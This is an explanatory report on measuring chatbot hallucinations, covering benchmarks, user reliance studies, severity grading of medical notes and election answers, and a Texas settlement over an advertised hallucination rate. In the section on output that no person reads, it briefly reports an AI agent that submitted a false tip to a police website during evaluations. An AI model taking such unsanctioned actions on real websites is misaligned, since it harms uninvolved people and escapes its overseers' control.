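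For each test, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's best score across all effort settings. A customer has to choose one setting at a time, and can't tell from these scores whether the setting with the fewest hallucinations also scores best on other tests. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and give the company's internal hallucination benchmark as an example.

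### From memory or with search

The blog post on GPT-5.2 reports a lower hallucination rate when the model could browse the web. But search can also lead the model to answer questions it might otherwise have declined, and what it finds may be false.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares results from August 2024 and August 2025, between which the chatbots began searching the live web. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of answers that repeated the false claim almost doubled, to 35%.

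The headline makes the change look worse than it was. A rate that almost doubled to 35% must have started at about 18%. If the remaining answers rejected the false claim, correct answers also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose by a third, from about 26% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse it is for a chatbot to repeat a falsehood than to refuse to answer.

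The following January, 11 leading chatbots repeated the falsehood more than 28% of the time in a test of 10 claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In the summer of 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard's researchers to write 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concludes that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The claims and the tools differed, so the better result isn't clean evidence of a trend. All three tests also used only questions about falsehoods in circulation, which make up a small part of what people ask.

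The quality of search results seems to matter more than whether the model searches. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes an experiment in which models labeled claims by how true they were. From memory alone, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that gives each label equal weight and equals 1 when every label is right. Well-chosen evidence helped most, while extra reasoning added very little and built-in web search did not solve the problem.

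Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested models in the period when good evidence may not exist yet. Its staff asked three versions of Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after Full Fact published articles about them. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models gave correct answers within days, but others still gave false ones after a correction was online. Without the total number of answers, we can't convert this count into a rate or compare it with NewsGuard's rate.

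Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a second project, in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 ordinary public questions every day for ten weeks. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The team scored the answers for accuracy, consistency, sourcing, balance and whether the information was current. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

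The errors were less conspicuous. Chatbots gave outdated policies or figures as current, or stated a rule from one of the UK's four nations as though it applied in all of them, so an answer could be true in England but false in Scotland. Testing on a single day could have missed some of these failures or made them look permanent. Even with repeated testing, 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate.

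### Subject, length and language

An error rate measured in one setting can't be applied to another without knowing the mix of questions. Suppose a model gets 2% of common questions wrong and 40% of obscure ones. Its error rate will be about 4% in a service where 5% of the questions are obscure, and 21% in a specialist service where half are.

GPT-5 made major errors in 7.3% of its responses to prompts like those of ordinary ChatGPT users, but it got about 49% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. The two tests differ in more than how obscure their subjects are, so obscurity can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. How much a model knows also varies by subject. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies each led in at least one of the six fields they tested, which is a reason to test a model on the subject it will be used for.

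Some high published error rates include problems other than falsehoods. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers five chatbots gave to medical questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, but an answer can be incomplete without containing a false sentence. In 2025, DW reported that journalists at 22 public broadcasters, including DW itself, had found that four assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that, in the same study, Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, while the others ranged from 30% for Perplexity to 37% for Copilot. Most of Gemini's problems concerned sources, which it left out or attributed wrongly in 72% of responses. The study also found plain falsehoods,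 such as Perplexity's claim that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain a falsehood. At GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8% per claim, if errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has about an 8% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a document with 100 claims has about a 55% chance. In its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, Artificial Analysis therefore gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model with a low rate of falsehoods per claim could still fail many of these tasks.

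The evidence on whether language affects the rate is mixed. The broadcasters found about the same level of problems in every language and country. Stanford HAI reports that a model from the region outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of Arabic tests. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. Those tests measure correct answers, not confident falsehoods, and a model that did badly in dialect could in principle have declined to answer more often. The assistants the broadcasters tested could also draw on published news in each language, which may have hidden gaps in what the models had learned.

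### When no person reads the output first

A person who reads an answer can doubt it before acting on it. This check is becoming less common because many models now work as agents, which use software to carry out tasks and may send a message or fill in a form without anyone looking at it. The middle factor in the expected-harm formula from the first section is the probability that someone acts on a false answer. When a program acts on the output automatically, that probability is 1 for the first step.

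Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 forms and puts a false statement in 2% of them. If nobody checks the forms, 20 false ones go out, but if a clerk reads each form and catches three quarters of the errors, only five do. The model's error rate is 2% in both cases, so a benchmark of the model alone would not show the difference.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and Fortune reported the case that month. The tip was marked as spam, so the harm seems to have been small. But the people exposed to it, detectives and potentially anyone the police might have investigated, had not chosen to consult a chatbot.

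Haiku 4.5 had the second-lowest hallucination rate of the 26 models in Stanford's Index, on a test with instructions to abstain when unsure and no penalty for abstaining. An agent filling in a form may have no such instruction, and the form may have no field for "I don't know". The benchmark rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model will submit falsehoods in that setting.

Without a reader, there is also no one well placed to notice a mistake. It took two months for anyone to detect the false tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This didn't make the model less likely to write something false, but it stopped those tests from sending falsehoods to anyone outside.

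## When do people believe a false answer and act on it?

A false answer given to a person usually does harm only if that person believes it, fails to catch the mistake and acts on it. In the expected-harm formula from the first section, these steps make up a single factor, the probability that someone acts on the answer. One can split that factor into parts:

P(acts) = b × (1 − v × s) × a

Here b is the share of readers who believe the answer, v is the share of believers who check it, s is the share of checks that reveal the mistake, and a is the share of those still convinced who act on the answer. If half of the believers check and half of the checks reveal the mistake, three quarters of the believers still believe the false answer.

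People don't always follow this sequence. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026; O'Laughlin works at the consultancy Analysis Group) point out that someone may doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without finding an error. All 18 studies in their review examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. No study covers all three, so the evidence for each link comes mostly from separate experiments.

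### Believing the answer

In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated fluent hallucinations at 6.28 on average and true text at 5.78. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), so it doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. A sample this small could also miss a modest ability to tell the two apart. The proposed explanation is that polished prose used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject, which made it a rough sign of competence. It now takes almost no effort to produce with a language model, but readers still respond to it as before.

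Readers did better in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), where they agreed more with a scientifically accurate dialogue (5.64 on average) than with a moderately pseudoscientific one (4.09). Agreement was about the same (4.03) for a strongly pseudoscientific dialogue, which included claims about electromagnetic fields generated by muscles.

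Participants in both experiments rated texts, and being asked to rate a text prompts people to consider whether it is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in cooperative conversation seldom do this unprompted. Someone trying to finish a task may therefore be less critical than these ratings suggest.

A chatbot's manner also affects whether people believe its false answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and got a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. McVerry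 doesn't give the size of the effect. In contrast, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) reports that, in a difficult quiz, a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to false answers than a neutral one did. Politeness and chattiness may well have different effects.

Reasons can make a falsehood more convincing. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which false reasoning from a chatbot increased belief in false information, and could persuade people more than honest reasoning did. The trial used deliberately deceptive explanations, but a model that has sampled a false answer can also produce plausible reasons for it without anyone intending to deceive.

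### Checking it

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people check answers when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's false answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

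Nearly three quarters of participants either opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions (82 people) or never did (63 people). Whether the chatbot's answer was true or false made no detectable difference to whether they checked elsewhere.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sites. But all participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so catching the chatbot's errors may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check.

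Checking on ordinary websites didn't help much either. The number of sites a participant visited did not predict accuracy, but the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants settled for a single source that agreed with the chatbot. Web searches were also unusually likely to mislead on these questions, because the researchers had picked each false answer from common misleading search results. Checking an elevator's load limit should work much better, since the manager only has to read the plate.

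In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues cite, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend a second AI source as a check. But individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who consult several AI tools may therefore be more accurate for other reasons, so the result isn't good evidence that consulting more tools corrects mistakes.

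Liao and Sundar tested a check built into the chatbot. Some participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had neither. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who just saw the icon. Every answer was false, so the experiment didn't test how the button affects trust in a true one.

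### Acting on it

Yazan and colleagues recorded whether each participant's final choice matched the chatbot's answer. Half the participants used a warm chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of choosing it from the warm one.

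Warmth probably increases agreement with answers in general, whether true or false. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for false answers, but the estimate for true answers was nearly as large (odds 1.9 times as high, compared with 2.1 for false answers) and narrowly missed significance. Warmth did not measurably reduce accuracy.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people on more realistic tasks, involving medical decisions, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their ordinary resources. Given clinical scenarios, participants tried to identify a relevant condition and choose an appropriate course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers also tested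 the models alone on the same ten scenarios.

| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose an appropriate course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The models alone missed the condition in about 5% of cases, but people using them missed it in more than 65%, so most of those failures must have arisen in the exchange between user and model. A user may, for example, leave out an important symptom or overlook the right suggestion in a reply that contains several. The models alone were wrong about the course of action in about 44% of cases, and their users in more than 55%, so model error could account for a much larger share of those failures.

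People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. This shows that the chatbots failed to help, but it does not show that they led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Making a model more accurate may therefore do little for its users if their exchanges with it still fail.

Some people act on a falsehood despite their doubts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who put plausible misinformation into a model's responses while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The participants who relied most on the model copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial work of understanding the task. Some hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it.

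### General warnings

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but it seems to change users' behaviour very little. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students using ChatGPT for diagnosis followed its advice about as much with the standard warning as without it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three measures on 400 people who received advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. The measures were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words the model was unsure of, and advice that only implied the answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly.

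A warning that lowers trust in every answer can do more harm than good. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and a warning makes people reject a tenth of the true answers and a tenth of the false ones. Per 100 answers, they avoid one falsehood and lose nine correct answers. The warning is worthwhile only if acting on a falsehood does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a true answer.

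Yazan and colleagues found that doubt does reduce agreement with true answers. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were far less likely to agree with its answer, whether it was right or wrong. However, they rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

Studies of news and other online content point to the same risk. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested explainer videos about generative AI on 897 Canadian adults and found that the videos made news less believable. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports a study in which labelling content as AI-generated sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct scientific information less so. These results may not apply to chatbots, whose users already know that a machine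 wrote the answer.

More specific information seems to work better. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people given a full briefing rated the believability of false claims at 2.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for people without one. Belief in true claims stayed almost the same. The improvement is small and concerns misinformation in general, but it shows that scepticism about false claims need not spread to true ones. Blanchard and colleagues also cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three domains. With a notice that a chatbot often gets load limits wrong, the building manager would know which answer to check.

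### Stated uncertainty and longer explanations

Unlike a general warning, wording such as "I'm not sure" can vary with the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured two gaps between models and their readers. The calibration gap is the difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the model's. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence is than the reader's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

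Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty, and analysed the results as if each answer had come with the wording that matched the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

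This is encouraging, but such wording can't reveal an error that the model repeats on every run. Another limitation is that the experiments measured how confident readers said they were but did not measure what they then decided.

Explanations can be harmful when they give no sign that the answer may be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Explanations also led people to rate the responses more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. When an explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less. A model that removed such contradictions without correcting the answer would therefore make its mistakes harder to spot. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* reports that people also gave a chatbot's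 advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation suggested the advice might be poor.

### Source links

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues attribute this to easier checking, since a link saves the reader from having to search.

People don't necessarily open the links, though. The chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* had instructions to include links with every answer, yet those links accounted for only 1% of participants' visits to non-AI websites. Participants also had a search button beside the chatbot and may have preferred to look for themselves. Nor does a working link guarantee that an answer is true. Yazan and colleagues made sure that the links worked for both true and false answers, so a reader who saw only that a source existed couldn't have told which answers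 were true.

### Stated trust and observed action

People's reports of their trust can be a poor guide to their behavior. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 participants in Yazan and colleagues' study described checking selectively, but according to browser records, only 54 opened non-AI sites for some questions and not others.

People's stated trust in AI can also change without changing how much a falsehood affects them. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing a car were more satisfied with a language model than with ordinary search, even when the model led them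 to less accurate decisions. A deployer that relied on satisfaction surveys would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

| Study | What people reported | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond "Made with AI"* | Ratings of true and false text | – |
| *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* | Credibility, agreement and willingness to share | – |
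| Steyvers and colleagues | Confidence in the answer | – |
| Liao and Sundar | Credibility of the chatbot | Clicks on the checking button |
| Bo and colleagues | Confidence in their decisions | Use of right and wrong advice |
| Yazan and colleagues | Trust, confidence and perceived difficulty | Pages opened and answers chosen |
| Kıyak and colleagues | – | Whether students took diagnostic advice |
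| Bean and colleagues | – | Condition and course of action chosen |

Even the observed actions were mostly choices in an exercise. Bean and colleagues' participants decided what a patient in a scenario should do, so a wrong choice did not affect their own health. People might check more carefully when their own health or money is at stake, or less carefully when they are frightened or in a hurry. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies that could settle this.

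## How can the severity of a falsehood be graded?

Severity is the harm a falsehood would do if someone acted on it. The expected-harm formula from the first section multiplies that loss by the likelihood of the falsehood and the likelihood of reliance. A fuller version also takes account of how many people the falsehood affects, whether anyone notices it and whether they can undo the damage:

expected harm per answer = P(false) × P(acts) × n × loss × (1 − d × r)

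Here n is the number of people who bear the loss, d is the chance that someone notices the mistake in time to respond, and r is the share of the loss that they can then undo.

Detection and reversibility help only in combination. A customer who was given false opening hours finds out as soon as she reaches the locked door, but she can't undo the trip. A bank might fully refund a payment to a wrong account, but the payer may not notice the mistake for years. In both cases d × r is close to zero and nearly the whole loss remains. As for n, the building manager from earlier sections acts only once on a false load limit, but everyone who rides in the elevator is exposed.

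### When fewer errors do more harm

Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two assistants and tests each on the same 10,000 questions. Half of customers who get a false answer act on it, whatever the topic. Acting on a false opening time costs a customer $20 in wasted travel, none of it recoverable, so each such answer does $10 of expected harm. Acting on a false dose costs $5,000 in treatment and lost work, but in 40% of cases someone notices in time to avoid 90% of that loss. Each false dose does 0.5 × $5,000 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = $1,600 of expected harm.

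| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| False opening times | 295 | 80 |
| False doses | 5 | 20 |
| All false answers | 300 | 100 |
| Harm from false opening times | $2,950 | $800 |
| Harm from false doses | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Total expected harm | $10,950 | $32,800 |

Assistant B makes a third as many errors but does three times as much harm. It would be the better choice only if the expected harm from a false dose were less than about $143. The same figures could help set the penalty for errors on each kind of question in a test.

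The $5,000 is the weak point, because few deployers could defend such a figure for their own customers. People who grade severity in practice therefore mostly use categories.

### Grading AI-written medical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 transcript-note pairs.

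Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each pair of transcript and note. They labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and "minor" otherwise. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements between the two doctors.

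| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Share of errors that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 16.7% |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of major errors. Notes averaged 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations. An omission isn't a confident falsehood, but a note that leaves out an allergy can be just as dangerous as one that invents a prescription. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical recommendations, likewise treats failing to prevent harm as part of clinical safety.

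The most common hallucinations were fabrications (43%), followed by negations (30%), which deny something clinically relevant. Asgari and colleagues found negations most worrying because a reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is right. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of the note that tells colleagues and patients what to do next.

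Grading by severity affected which prompts looked best. One revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, but most were minor, and it reduced both major and minor omissions. A developer who counted only hallucinations would have rejected it. When another prompt had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript, major hallucinations rose to 25, compared with 4 under a structured prompt without that step.

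For the major errors, two of the authors then estimated the harm that might follow, using a scale based on standards for medical devices. It combines the outcome with the number of patients affected:

| Outcome | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
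| Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

"Major" has a different meaning on this scale, where it is the second-highest class of harm. A separate scale grades likelihood from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of cases, to "very high", for more than 90%. A chart then combines the harm and likelihood grades into a level of risk.

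All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's own product. The experiments tested only one model, which is now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The procedure is more useful than the rates, and it is still unusual. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

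Some researchers grade a falsehood by its outcome alone. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted deliberately wrong next steps in a patient's care into five World Health Organization classes, from no harm to death. They labelled 259 and judged 13 harmless, which left 246 for the analysis. The researchers could then test whether a model resists a potentially fatal suggestion better than a mildly harmful one.

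### Harm to the person asking

A doctor reading an AI-written note may know the patient and can correct mistakes, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a symptom often has no way to check the answer. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 15,555 real health conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

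An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each response from 1 to 7 on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of any safeguards, then gave an overall safety score on which 1 was the most dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the overall score of its worst response and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or below. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Most high-risk conversations scored 2 or 3, and only about 4–6% of all conversations scored 1.

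These figures are not rates of falsehood, because a response could be high-risk for lacking a warning or not sending the user to a doctor, even if every sentence in it was true. Scoring each conversation by its worst response also gives longer conversations more chances to count as high-risk.

The high-risk share rose with each generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. This doesn't prove that the models became more dangerous, because people may have brought harder or more personal questions to the newer ones. Still, a fall in hallucination rates can't be taken as evidence that health advice is getting safer.

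### Do graders agree?

A severity grade is a judgement, and a second grader may judge differently. Raw agreement can be misleading when serious errors are rare. If two graders each marked 5% of sentences as major at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of sentences, because both would usually pick "not major". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

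It is 0 for graders who agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 for graders who always agree.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report a kappa of 0.78 (82% observed agreement, 17% chance agreement), but it measures how well another AI model's topic labels, such as "symptom question", matched one author's on 100 messages, not agreement about harm. To check the harm scores, an author read 100 conversations per country and found a concrete failure, such as unsafe advice about dosage, in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. This suggests few false alarms, but the check relied on an author rather than a panel of clinicians scoring the same answers independently, and it couldn't reveal dangerous answers that the judge had missed.

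Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review every note, so they could have calculated how often the doctors agreed on what counts as major, but their article doesn't report this. If the doctors often disagreed, the 44% figure depends heavily on the senior clinician who settled the disputes.

### Errors that could cost someone a vote

Errors in election information can be graded more simply, by whether they could stop someone from voting. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers asked the services popular questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 closely contested races.

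*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About 42% of the faulty answers therefore had these more serious errors.

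The severity of a falsehood can depend on the direction of the error. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted them could register too late, whereas deadlines that were too early would probably just have made her hurry. Severity also depends on when the voter discovers the mistake. She loses almost nothing if she discovers it before the real deadline, but afterwards the loss may be impossible to reverse.

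One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Gardner doesn't break down the misleading answers by service, so these figures don't establish which service put the most votes at risk. They also leave out failures to answer. For the same questions, 32% of attempts in Spanish and 14% in English produced a refusal, an error or no answer. A refusal isn't a falsehood, but it may still leave someone without the information she needs to vote.

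Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses to NPR. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had also checked Claude's answers on the website and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". Its objection seems to be to NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, and doesn't address the findings on deadlines.

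Anthropic's objection matters when estimating the size of the risk, because most voters use the website or the app. The nonprofit's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement.

To estimate harm from these percentages, one needs to know how many people were exposed. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Neither figure measures how many people asked about logistics, or how many relied on the answer without checking an official site.

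Suppose, though, that 100,000 voters each asked one logistics question and got answers like those in the October sample. About 5,900 would get a potentially misleading answer. If a tenth of them acted on it and didn't discover the error in time, 590 people would miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a step, although some of them would still manage to vote.

### The advertised rate of Pieces Technologies

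When a company advertises a severity rate, its customers need to know what the company counts as severe. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' care inside hospitals' electronic records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and that the company had announced producing more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients.

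Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could not have told from them whether critical errors were rarer than severe ones.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated and alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate". He also said the claims might have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The two sides settled in September 2024 through an assurance of voluntary compliance, which Pieces said was not a financial settlement.

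Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate", which it called the sole focus of the agreement, and said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly disclose in its advertising how it defines the metrics it uses, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Alternatively, Kelley Drye notes, it can have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces must also make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the attorney general can rescind it after one year on request.

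The duty to disclose definitions is important because the advertised rate implies very different totals depending on its unit. If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per sentence, and each summary had about 29 sentences, like the notes that Asgari and colleagues graded, the upper limit would be nearly 1,600.

The meaning of "severe" could make an even bigger difference. In the notes GPT-4 wrote, about 650 of every 100,000 sentences contained a major hallucination, hundreds of times the rate that Pieces advertised. Pieces's figure could still be right, because the company may have counted only errors that could kill someone, or only those left after a person had reviewed the draft. Without the definitions, a hospital can't tell whether the product is much safer or the company defines "severe" much more narrowly.

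### Facts outside the answer

No one can grade severity reliably from the text alone, because harm depends on who uses the answer. Advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. To measure this, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their AI judge score each response again, this time with a profile of the user compiled from earlier conversations. The share of responses rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation were judged unsafe for the person asking, and conversations about fitness went from among the safest to among the riskiest.

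Some of that increase may come from the method, because a judge that has read a list of someone's illnesses may become more cautious about any advice. One could test this by giving the judge another user's profile and seeing whether the scores fell as much.

If the result holds up, giving models access to users' conversation histories could be a practical way to solve part of the problem, because those histories already contained the information needed to avoid most of the harms that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella document. A model still couldn't account for an illness the user had never mentioned.

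### Grave harms that almost never happen

Rare errors are hard to measure even when everyone agrees on what counts as severe. If a tester checks N answers and finds no severe error, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3/N. Showing that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 answers without a severe error. Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors £5 a note, so having two doctors check 300,000 notes would cost about £3 million. If the doctors found one severe error, they would need to check about 474,000 notes in total to show the same thing. Any severe error that both doctors overlooked would make the system seem safer than it was.

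Small tests give very little information about such rates. Each of the experiments on GPT-4 used 25 notes, and finding no major error in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. That range covers the "very low" and "low" grades of likelihood and part of "medium".

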